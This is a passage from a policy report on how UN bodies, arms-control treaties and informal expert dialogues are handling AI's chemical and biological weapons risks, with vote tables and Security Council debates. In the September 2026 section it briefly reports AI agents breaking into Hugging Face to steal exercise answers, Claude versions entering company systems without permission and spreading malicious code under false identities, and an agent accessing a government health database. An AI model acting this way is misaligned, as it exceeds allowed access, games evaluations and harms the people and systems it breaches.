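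The best evidence that the two sides could agree on a remedy comes from a joint UNODA and SIPRI project on civilian AI. In its report, SIPRI (2025) concluded that "responsible innovation", in which developers consider possible harm throughout their work, could address the full range of risks, but that the AI community was adopting it inconsistently. It called this a collective action problem that needs governments to intervene and coordinate internationally. Three months later, Anthropic described the problem in much the same way when it dropped its promise to pause.

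### Whether the UN could supply the expertise

UNIDIR has 77 full-time staff, according to its annual roundup (UNIDIR (2026)), and they cover everything from small arms to outer space. Voluntary contributions made up 93 per cent of its funding in 2025. The donors included all five permanent members of the Security Council, and UNIDIR regards this as a sign of its independence. Having all five as donors certainly helps UNIDIR get a hearing in Moscow and Beijing as well as in Washington, but it might also make researchers hesitate to study how a particular donor could use AI in a secret weapons programme.

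Nine governments and Microsoft were funding UNIDIR's AI research when Puscas wrote her primer. There is no sign that the funding affected her conclusions, but if UNIDIR began to assess individual companies' models, it would need stricter rules on taking their money.

With this staff and budget, UNIDIR could not do the work of an AI safety institute. A single trial like Active Site's would occupy about one in twenty of its staff for more than a year, and the trial would also need biologists and a laboratory. A proper test also requires access to a version of the chatbot with the safety filters switched off, preferably one that the company has not yet released. None of the three UN bodies appears to have arranged such access with a developer.

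UNIDIR is better equipped to interpret the tests. It briefed the Security Council on AI safety in 2025 and has several years of funding to monitor the security implications of frontier technologies. A couple of specialists could read each major trial and tell BWC members, within weeks of its publication, what it found and how far to trust it. Such briefs would be much cheaper than a laboratory, and diplomats would not have to rely on three-year-old tests. If an AI institute let the same specialists read some confidential results on its premises, they could also tell governments whether the published summaries were fair. Governments that distrust American and British assessments would then have a second opinion, though not an independent test.

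## What UN votes and debates show about room for agreement

UNIDIR could explain tests of AI models to diplomats, but only governments can act on the results. The best public evidence of what they might agree to is how they vote in the General Assembly and what they tell the Security Council. In both places, they have treated AI mainly as something armies use. Chemical and biological weapons have separate resolutions and disputes, and governments have linked these weapons to AI mostly in a few speeches.

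### How governments voted in 2025

The First Committee votes on its drafts every autumn and sends them to the full Assembly, which nearly always adopts them. In 2025 the committee approved 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Excluding those on nuclear arms, six of the drafts are relevant to AI or to chemical and biological weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the results as votes for, votes against and abstentions.

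| Subject | Draft | Main sponsor | Committee | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | L.46 | Netherlands and South Korea | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| Autonomous weapons | L.41 | Austria | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Role of science and technology | L.21 | India | No vote | No vote |
| Keeping WMD from terrorists | L.22 | India | No vote | No vote |
| Biological Weapons Convention | L.60 | Hungary | No vote | No vote |
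| Chemical Weapons Convention | L.62 | Poland | 151–10–13 | 155–9–11 |

In the text on military AI, which its sponsors first introduced in 2024, governments encouraged one another to pursue "national, regional, subregional and global efforts" on the subject and agreed to hold a three-day meeting. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it in the Assembly. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. (Klare puts the committee vote at 166 in favour, not 163. The UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) also records how delegations meant to vote, which may explain the difference.)

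Even fewer governments objected to the meeting itself. In a separate vote, the committee approved the paragraph that set it up by 148 to three, though fewer delegations took part.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the meeting, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first of its kind under UN auspices. Non-governmental organisations also attended. The resolution, which UNODA quotes, asked governments only to "further share perspectives", so the 167 that voted for it were supporting talks that could not bind them. Their votes are weak evidence that they would accept a duty to test AI models or report the results.

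Austria and 30 co-sponsors asked for more in their text on autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a further human decision. In it, the Assembly called on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to work towards completing the elements of a legal instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". The sponsors lost some support as a result. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained, although China had neither opposed the military AI text nor abstained on it. Belarus, which had abstained on the military AI text, voted against this one.

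Support has held since then. In 2026, 163 states backed the resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The 2025 version also mentioned terrorists, at least indirectly. A passage that Stop Killer Robots quotes warns of proliferation "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". The concern there is armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. A ban on those weapons would not stop a chatbot from explaining virology to the same groups.

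### Where AI and biological weapons meet

Two of the 2025 resolutions have AI in the title. One is about military AI, and the other, the new resolution 80/23, is about AI in nuclear command systems. Four of the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the NPT opposed resolution 80/23. Neither resolution is about chemical or biological weapons, which governments deal with in the yearly resolutions on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and terrorism.

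The subjects come closest together under India's resolution on science and technology. The Secretary-General's survey of new technology falls under the same item of the General Assembly's agenda, and in the 2025 survey António Guterres discussed both biological design tools and language models. Delegates therefore have a UN document that connects AI with biological weapons, but they receive it as background reading for a general resolution on science.

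That resolution passed without a vote, as did those on the BWC and on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. They were among only 14 drafts in 2025 on which no delegation asked for a vote, even on a single paragraph. The United States, Russia and China, which agree on little else in the committee, all allowed them to pass. Keeping these weapons from terrorists has about as much support as any goal at the UN.

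States may still disagree about a text they adopt by consensus. Britain, France, the United States and Iran all explained their positions on the science text, and Belarus and the United States did so on the BWC. The committee also passed, without a vote, a text on dumping radioactive waste, although the American delegate had "substantive concerns" about its wording on radiological weapons, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate agreed that it was critical to keep such weapons from states and private groups, but thought the resolution was the wrong place to deal with them.

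A government can let a text pass if it expects it to have no effect. The United States did not block the BWC resolution in 2025, but the following August it raised difficulties over the phrase "legally binding" in the convention's working group, where the wording might have consequences. A delegation's conduct in such negotiations is a better guide to what its government will do than its silence in the First Committee.

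### The quarrel over chemical weapons

The voting on the CWC resolution should worry anyone who wants the OPCW to take on AI. Delegates voted separately on 13 paragraphs after requests from Russia and Iran, and one paragraph won only 75 votes in the committee, with 10 against and 60 abstentions. By contrast, every paragraph of the military AI text that went to a separate vote received at least 143 votes in favour.

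Governments were thus more divided over how to carry out the chemical weapons ban, which nearly all of them have accepted, than over a new military technology. The dispute is probably about who has used chemical weapons, since Russia, Syria and Ukraine were among the countries that explained their votes, and it may have little to do with new technology. But a proposal on AI would go to the same governments. If its sponsors put it in the CWC resolution, they would risk a dispute over Syria or Ukraine before anyone discussed AI.

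### What a vote measures

Governments often decide their votes on issues other than the subject in a resolution's title. In 2025 the United States abstained on a Japanese resolution about nuclear disarmament because of several paragraphs, including some on gender and the UN's development goals. It said it supported the step-by-step approach "at the heart of this resolution", so the abstention alone would mislead a reader about the American position on disarmament.

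A draft's sponsor also affects how governments vote. Russia's draft on civilian AI won less than half as many votes in November 2026 as the Dutch and South Korean text on military AI had won a year earlier, but that gap is not enough to show that governments find civilian AI the harder subject.

In 2025, American diplomats asked sponsors to bring back many of the nuclear texts only every two or three years, "to avoid having the same contentious votes every year". The request has some merit, because a tenth vote on an unchanged text adds little evidence to the first nine. A change of position is more informative. The American reversal on military AI between 2024 and 2025 shows that a government's vote can change much faster than the technology or the wording does.

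The list of opponents is a better guide to the room for agreement than the size of the majority. Two of the five governments that voted against the military AI text, the United States and Russia, could each veto a binding rule in the Security Council, even if twenty more governments supported the text in the Assembly.

### The Security Council's meetings on AI

The Security Council has held four main meetings on AI since 2023.

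| Date | Chair | Briefers | Prominent concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | James Cleverly, Britain's foreign secretary | António Guterres and outside experts | Global rules, repression, help for those seeking weapons |
| December 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Guterres and outside experts | Cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, inequality |
| September 2025 | Lee Jae Myung, South Korea's president | Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi | Military misuse, cyberattacks, inequality |
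| September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister | Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue | Loss of control, misuse, reporting of incidents |

At the first meeting, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Cleverly, a British minister, warned the Council that AI could help both states and non-state actors seek weapons, according to *UN Security Council Meets For The First Time*, a news report reposted by WNU Editor (2023). He gave this warning more than three months before the Bletchley summit.

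The later meetings did not build on this. Digital Watch's summary of the December 2024 session, *9821st meeting* (2024), lists cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and growing inequality among the risks speakers emphasised. Members also held informal Arria-formula meetings, at which the Council takes no decisions. One in December 2023 was about hate speech and disinformation, and another in April 2025 was about safe and trustworthy AI, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council.

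The September 2025 debate was the most inclusive because countries outside the Council could also speak. It ran for more than three hours and then resumed twice. South Korea had planned it to "foster a shared understanding" of AI's opportunities and challenges, according to the UN transcript, and not to negotiate a text. According to the Stimson Center, Lee recalled that the UN's central concern at its founding was how to manage nuclear weapons. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules as members' main concerns, and reports that they disagreed on whether to govern AI centrally or nationally.

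Britain's David Lammy mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, while Algeria and China spoke more generally about armed groups and terrorists. All three were giving speeches about AI as a whole, and nobody had asked the Council to decide anything about these risks. On the last day of the year, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security, which the Stimson Center describes as Slovenia's initiative at the end of its Council term. The other eleven Council members, including four of the five permanent members, did not take part.

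### The meeting of September 2026

France called the next meeting in response to two sets of accidents that summer, as Barrot explains in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the magazine *Le Grand Continent*. In the first, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they had to solve. In the second, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to spread malicious code by creating false identities.

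Neither accident involved chemical or biological weapons. But according to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the subject belonged in the Security Council partly on the grounds that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. This argument made sense because the Council deals with threats to international peace, and a model that helps someone start an epidemic fits that description more easily than one that cheats on a test.

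The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council along with Bengio. Altman told members that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. Amodei argued that misuse and loss of control were both serious enough for the Council and should not be left to economic or technology ministries, according to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (2026).

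Amodei also made the most specific proposal on mass-casualty weapons. He wanted governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes two further proposals. One was for systems that would let states assess the most capable models and verify that other states were keeping their commitments. The other was for common standards for testing models and a system for notifying governments of serious incidents.

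Agreement on the ban should be possible, but by itself it would change little because the BWC and resolution 1540 already cover such work by governments and terrorists. The ban might still be useful as a political signal, or as a first agreement that makes a second one easier.

Only the other two proposals would change anything, because they would give governments a way to find out what a model can do. They are also much harder to agree on, because they depend on American and Chinese consent. Amodei's list includes both a promise that most governments have already made and inspections that no government with leading developers has yet offered.

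Delangue's advice is hard to reconcile with Amodei's on biology. Delangue warned of an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and called for more use of open-source tools to spread AI's abilities. That may well help a small company defend itself against hackers, but it would also put more models beyond their developers' control.

### Why the Council has not decided anything

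The Security Council has not yet adopted a resolution on AI and weapons. A resolution would need nine votes and no veto, and statements by at least two permanent members make that unlikely.

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States in September 2026, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks began with human control, but that each state should decide on its own controls and that international talks should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. Talks strictly between governments would leave out the companies that had just briefed the Council. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security, which commits China to very little.

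The United States and Russia would not necessarily veto every text. A permanent member's public refusal is better evidence of a resolution's prospects than another member's public support, because a single veto can stop it. But the American and Russian objections are to international control of AI in general, and may not apply to a short resolution that reminded states of their duties under resolution 1540 and asked them to report what they require of AI developers. Resolution 1540 left each government to write its own laws, which is close to what both countries say they prefer.

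Language on technology has been contentious even in a non-binding text. On 11 September 2026 the Security Council met to mark 25 years since the attacks on New York and Washington, with militants' use of AI and drones high on the agenda. Members were due to adopt a presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years. Talks over its references to particular groups and its new language on technology were reportedly tense, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). All fifteen members must agree to such a statement, so any one of them can hold out for different wording.

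Recent events also draw attention away from biology, because a minister with ten minutes to speak will tend to choose a danger that has already made the news. Everyone accepts that the break-in at Hugging Face took place, and on the day of the Council's meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. No comparable attack with a biological weapon has occurred, and the evidence that AI would help with one is still mixed.

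This helps explain why autonomous weapons also get more attention. They have been the subject of a campaign and at least ten years of talks in Geneva, and armies are using increasingly autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a SIPRI Yearbook chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how debate on these weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, the year in which the Secretary-General also published his first report on military AI. A government that wants to start a similar process on AI and biological weapons would have to find sponsors, staff and a place on the agenda.

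### Where governments might agree

All four briefers in September 2026 asked for better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio called for a common definition and a shared mechanism, Altman for fast and accurate classification, Amodei for a notification system, and Delangue for stronger disclosure standards. Such agreement is rare between Delangue, whose company promotes open models, and Altman and Amodei, whose companies keep theirs closed. The Center on International Cooperation also lists a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China among that week's developments, so the two governments could evidently agree on something practical while their representatives contradicted each other in the Council.

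Governments could use incident reporting to share warnings about weapons, but only if they define an incident broadly enough. The accidents that prompted the meeting were escapes and break-ins. A laboratory trial in which a new model greatly helps novices is not an accident, because the model did what the testers asked. Under a narrow definition, governments might never hear about such a trial, though they would hear about a hacked database within days. Altman's request for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share emerging threats comes closer to covering these trials.

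The easiest place to begin in the General Assembly would be India's resolution on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, because it already passes without a vote. India could add a non-binding sentence inviting governments to report what they ask AI developers to do to keep terrorists from misusing their models. If the United States and Russia let the sentence pass, supporters of a stronger text would have a reason to try for one in the Security Council. If either country asked for a vote on the sentence, those supporters would know that even a request for information was too much for that country.

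## How separate are the two communities, and does it matter?

Governments can't share warnings about AI models unless weapons experts work with the people who test AI. A common complaint is that the two groups rarely meet, because the diplomats are in Geneva and The Hague and the AI specialists are mostly in San Francisco and London. Part of this complaint can be checked against attendance records.

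### Who took part

The OPCW published the names of all members of its AI working group and the outside speakers it invited. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2025) covers the August 2025 session of the biological treaty's working group, and its *Provisional list of participants* (2025) covers the treaty's annual meeting that December. The table counts people who gave a frontier developer or an AI safety institute as their employer.

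| Record | Frontier developers | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW working group on AI, 15 members | One, from Google DeepMind | None |
| OPCW working group on AI, 14 invited speakers | One, from Google DeepMind | None |
| BWC working group, August 2025 | None | None |
| BWC annual meeting, December 2025 | One, from Anthropic | None in the American or British delegation |

Eight of the OPCW group's members came from universities. Its speakers included people from IBM, the chip company Nvidia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, though the group used an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help draft its report. The Director-General had asked the group which existing AI guardrails could help prevent misuse, and an AI safety institute would have been an obvious one to consult. But much of the group's work was on sensors, chemical analysis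 and training software, where people who test chatbots would have had little to offer.

The 25 American and British delegates at the BWC session in August 2025 came from foreign and defence ministries, the US energy and health departments, and government laboratories. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but its delegation of eleven included nobody with a stated role in AI, although it did include the head of the plant health inspectorate and a director of police forensics. Governments evidently bring specialists from other agencies to Geneva already, so they could bring AI testers too.

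By December the provisional list included someone from a frontier developer, Anthropic's head of global affairs. It also included the director of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, listed as the "Foundation Model Forum". Both registered with INHR, a non-governmental organisation, in a group that also included people from RAND and SIPRI. Two other organisations that work on AI risks, the Safe AI Forum and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, registered eight people between them. The United Nations (2025) report on the meeting records that thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended, the same number as on the provisional list. INHR was therefore probably there, but this doesn't confirm that any particular person was.

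A specialist from ARIA, a British research funding agency, registered with the Nuclear Threat Initiative in August and with INHR in December. The director of Tianjin University's biosafety centre was also on both organisations' lists. Much of the contact between the two communities may depend on a few people like these.

Counting names doesn't show who talked to whom or whether anyone learned anything. Some governments, including Saudi Arabia's, gave no employer for most of their delegates. The totals also depend on which companies count as frontier developers. Including IBM, which signed the Seoul commitments, would double the number of developers' staff among the OPCW's speakers. The lists leave out online events such as UNIDIR's February 2026 briefing on frontier AI and the BWC. They also date from 2025, and more developers may have gone to Geneva since.

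Disarmament specialists at AI meetings are harder to count. Governments and international organisations nominated the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, but a nomination doesn't show whether the nominee has ever worked on weapons. The summit declarations list the governments that signed but not the officials who attended. The texts themselves are weaker evidence than attendance lists would be, but they also suggest that the two communities are separate. The safety report's chapter on chemical and biological risks does not mention the OPCW, and only one summit text names the treaties.

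The complaint is about right for developers and government testers in 2025. It is less fair to the non-governmental organisations that work on AI, because several of them were already coming to Geneva.

### Why they work apart

Different ministries handle AI governance and arms control. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the technology ministry and its American counterpart to the Commerce Department, while the foreign and defence ministries supply most of the arms-control delegates. Each side has its own budgets and holds its own meetings, which officials from the other side don't have to attend.

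Even experts who meet in person find the division hard to overcome. In June 2025 more than fifty people from universities, companies and government met in Washington to discuss AI and biology, with some funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion. Participants complained that responsibility is scattered across agencies and that the subject lacks champions. One paper written for the event discussed whether the government should treat an AI that can design DNA as a munition, a software product or a public health issue, each of which would put a different department in charge. According to another paper, few people can keep up with both fields.

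The two fields also define risk differently. According to a third paper, some AI experts expect artificial general intelligence to end humanity and others welcome it. A common scheme divides the dangers of AI into malicious use, a race between developers, organisational failures and AI systems that escape control. Helping a terrorist make a weapon falls under only the first. Biosecurity specialists have traditionally tried to keep dangerous materials, equipment and knowledge away from unauthorised people, and they disagree about whether biological weapons are inevitable or still too difficult for most attackers.

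At the roundtable, some participants worried mainly that chatbots would help many more people attempt something dangerous, so they would want filters on popular models. Others worried that specialised design tools would let experts do something worse than they could before, so they would want oversight of a few research tools. Both groups could say they were reducing "AI biorisk" and still disagree about what to do first. The participants were Washington experts rather than treaty diplomats. Diplomats would have brought a third set of concerns, about what governments are doing in secret.

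The two communities also work at different speeds. The BWC's working group first met on 15 March 2023, according to CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the day before. The group's schedule gave it 60 days of substantive negotiation over almost four years, and its December 2025 session closed without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded.

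In August 2026 delegates had to work out whether "biannually", in a text from 2011, meant twice a year or every two years. CBW Events reported that they checked the other official languages and found that only the English was ambiguous. Such care is reasonable when any member can block the result, but an AI developer would have gained little from sending an engineer to Geneva that week. The consensus rule applies only to decisions, so it doesn't stop anyone from arranging a briefing, but it gives busy people less reason to come.

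Delegates have also argued about outside money and experts. In August the United States objected to letting a proposed BWC cooperation fund accept money from donors other than member states. Every other delegation that spoke wanted to allow more kinds of donors. They were thinking mainly of the European Union, but a strict rule might also exclude a foundation that wanted to pay for training on AI. Delegates could not agree on what should happen if an expert on the proposed science committee failed to declare a conflict of interest, which would matter a good deal if an AI developer's employee joined the committee.

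Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Participants in Washington suggested publishing general findings from tests and sharing the sensitive details through protected channels. Many engineers and most foreign diplomats could not use a channel that required a national security clearance.

### An argument from the AI side

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control is "unprepared to solve the challenges that frontier AI models will introduce" into warfare. They work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that also supplied a delegate to the BWC session in August 2025.

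They give several reasons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies are leading the development of AI. Software needs much less physical infrastructure than a bomb, and it can change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. Above all, nobody has an instrument that can establish whether an AI model is dangerous. By contrast, when a Cold War treaty between Washington and Moscow banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off.

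Fujimoto and Benz's point about measurement also applies to civilian models, since developers struggle to say when a model has crossed a threshold. The rest of their argument applies less well. They write about military AI, so they don't cover terrorists using chatbots. They also reason almost entirely from nuclear arms control, which they use as a stand-in for chemical and biological policy because they think several comparisons would fragment the argument.

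But the chemical treaty deals more directly with private industry than the others do. OPCW inspectors have visited commercial plants for decades, so arms control has more experience with companies than the nuclear comparison suggests. Fujimoto and Benz do discuss the BWC, mainly as a warning. They think its members have failed to agree on verification because so many governments and companies are involved, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology has peaceful uses, all of which is also true of AI.

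They conclude that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms-control research and learn how its specialists think about verification and deterrence. The advice is sensible, but a researcher who read only about nuclear strategy would not learn what an inspector looks for in a chemical plant.

### Weapons specialists at AI companies

Developers also get this knowledge by hiring people who already have it. According to Sofi, Anthropic's policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives would design tests of what Claude can do in these areas, develop ways to prevent misuse, and run a rapid response when the company detects a rise in worrying queries. Applicants need a working knowledge of "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material.

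Sofi compares such employees to the verification officers of international bodies. Their skills are comparable, but an OPCW inspector checks someone else's factory and reports to an organisation of 193 states, while a company's specialist checks the employer's own product. As Sofi points out, the company can overrule or dismiss its specialist. It also has no duty to share the findings with the OPCW.

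He also writes that no one in government matches these specialists' technical depth, which is hard to accept. Britain's delegation to the BWC in August 2025 included three people from its defence science laboratory. Such officials know about weapons, even if they may not have access to the models.

Hiring could bring the two communities closer or just move people from one to the other. So few people are expert in both AI and biology that a company that recruits one may leave a government office without any. This may be less of a problem for chemical weapons, because OPCW inspectors normally have to leave after seven years. A developer that hired a former inspector would gain someone who knows whom to call in The Hague, even if no formal channel exists. But a job advertisement is only evidence that a company wants such a person, not that it found one or that managers will listen to them when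 a launch is due.

### What the separation has cost

Sofi, Fujimoto and Benz, and the participants in the Washington roundtable all want closer contact of some kind. None of them describes a case in which a lack of contact led to duplicated work, a missed warning or a badly designed test. A few known episodes come close, and such cases may exist, though a missed warning about a weapon would probably stay secret.

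Using biology questions to judge chemical risk is the most likely example of a badly designed test. An OPCW chemist would probably have objected. But developers had other reasons for starting with biology, so their separation from the OPCW is at most part of the explanation.

The two communities seem likely to duplicate some work in future. Anthropic's policy manager would need a list of warning signs much like the one the OPCW's experts have recommended. The company has records of real queries, and the OPCW knows what preparations for a chemical attack look like. If each side writes its own list, both will probably be worse than one they wrote together.

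Out-of-date evidence has already been a problem for policymakers, but the separation between the two communities may not be the main cause. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. This happened in Washington, where officials can talk to developers fairly easily. Diplomats in Geneva would have had old results even with close ties to developers, because the research itself was slow.

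Anthropic announced publicly in May 2025 that it had strengthened its safeguards, so diplomats could get that warning without private contacts. But when BWC members met for two weeks that August, the list of participants included no AI developer they could ask what the tests had found. An answer might not have changed anything, because they were negotiating over permanent institutions, not how to respond to a particular model.

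Keeping the two communities separate also has some advantages. It limits how many people could leak a dangerous finding, and it gives companies less chance to shape rules that might one day bind them. These are reasons to control what the two sides share, but they hardly justify testing chemical risks without people who have investigated chemical attacks.

Developers could make it easier to measure any harm caused by the separation between the two communities. When they publish the results of testing a model for chemical weapons risk, they could say whether anyone with experience of inspections or real attacks helped design the test. An AI institute could then give the same model two tests, one designed with such help and one without. If the tests led to different conclusions about the danger, there would be documented evidence that the separation does harm.

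## Do informal dialogues change what governments do?

Weapons experts and AI specialists sometimes meet, mostly at gatherings that no government has to attend and that bind nobody. Think tanks, universities, science academies and a few governments have organised such meetings since 2019. The organisers hope that what the experts work out in private will later become part of official agreements.

### How private talks are meant to work

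If a diplomat suggests an idea during a negotiation, the other side may treat it as an offer. A professor or a retired general can suggest the same idea over dinner, and if it goes badly, their government can say it knew nothing about it. Over several meetings, the two sides discover which words they use differently, drop the ideas that neither government would accept, and write down the rest. The participants then brief officials they know. If a government needs a text quickly, perhaps because a summit is a week away, it can use one that experts from the other country have already reviewed.

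The usual precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when about thirty scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influencing several arms treaties, including the NPT and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But governments had their own reasons for signing those treaties, and the prize doesn't measure how much the scientists contributed to them.

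To show that an informal dialogue changed government policy, a historian would want to find an idea in the dialogue's papers before it appeared in an official text, and an official who admitted taking it from there. In a few cases involving AI and weapons, the idea did appear in a dialogue's papers first, but there is hardly any evidence of officials admitting that they got it there.

| Forum | Date | Convener | Participants | Output |
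|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI and security | Since October 2019 | Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University | American and Chinese experts | A glossary; proposals for red lines and a hotline |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Four meetings, 2023–2025 | Senior AI scientists | Mainly Western and Chinese scientists | A statement from each meeting |
| Trieste exercise | February 2024 | InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) | 38 experts from 32 countries | A report without recommendations |
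| Working group on AI and biology | Since May 2024 | INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Drawn from a dialogue with experts from 13 countries | 20 recommendations |
| Berlin conference on AI and WMD | June 2024 | German foreign ministry | Scientists, policy experts and diplomats | Discussion |
| Rabat conference on AI and the CWC | October 2024 | OPCW and Morocco | 190 people; 46 states parties | Discussion |
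| Asilomar conference | April 2026 | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) | More than 100 experts | Seven principles |

### A channel for AI incidents

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs the longest of these dialogues with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, with 14 rounds held so far, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). By contrast, the two governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to start a new one.

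The experts kept finding that they meant different things by the same terms, so they started with vocabulary and published a joint glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped them map "where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Brookings (2025) claims a larger success for the dialogue, whose participants had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions before Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The order of events supports this claim, but the claim comes from the dialogue's own organisers.

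The idea of a channel for AI incidents is easier to trace in public sources. In May 2026 a Tsinghua expert proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", according to the newsletter aisafetychina. She warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and that private groups were gaining the ability to use biology to cause harm.

In September two participants in the dialogue published more detailed proposals, described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline so that either government could quickly tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's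 nuclear command systems. About two weeks later, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

This is about as close a match as the public record offers, but it doesn't show that the experts caused the agreement. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave both governments a new reason to want such a channel, and hotlines are an old idea that any official could have suggested. A week before the summit, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. The glossary seems to have influenced the leaders even less. According to the White House, they agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a choice that seems unlikely to have come from a carefully negotiated glossary.

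Adoption also doesn't guarantee that an idea will work. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, has questioned the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. That delay would be a serious weakness in a cyber crisis, but it might be tolerable for a warning that a new model could help terrorists.

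Talks can also be useful without producing any text. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton urged the two presidents to discuss AI and biological weapons, mainly because each side might hold false beliefs about the other. If the United States shuts China out of a technology that prominent Americans say could end humanity, China may start to suspect the United States of also wanting biological weapons. Experts who have known each other for years may be able to correct such a belief, but nobody outside the talks would know that they had.

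### Red lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading computer scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the BWC or the CWC.

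Two months later, ministers in Seoul described a severe risk in similar terms and named both conventions. The wording could plausibly have reached them through Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the dialogues and was leading the scientific report that governments had requested at Bletchley. But the ministers wrote specifically about non-state actors and also cited resolution 1540, as disarmament diplomats normally do when they write about terrorism. The ministers may well have taken the wording from their own colleagues.

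China's response is more discouraging for the organisers. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed the Beijing statement, but the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' text in Seoul. If the scientists hoped that Chinese signatures would win the government's support, that had not happened by May.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which the scientists issued in Venice in September 2024, asks states to encourage AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification. Britain and the United States had set up their institutes the year before, so on this point the scientists were probably supporting a policy that governments had already chosen.

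### Twenty recommendations for the biological convention

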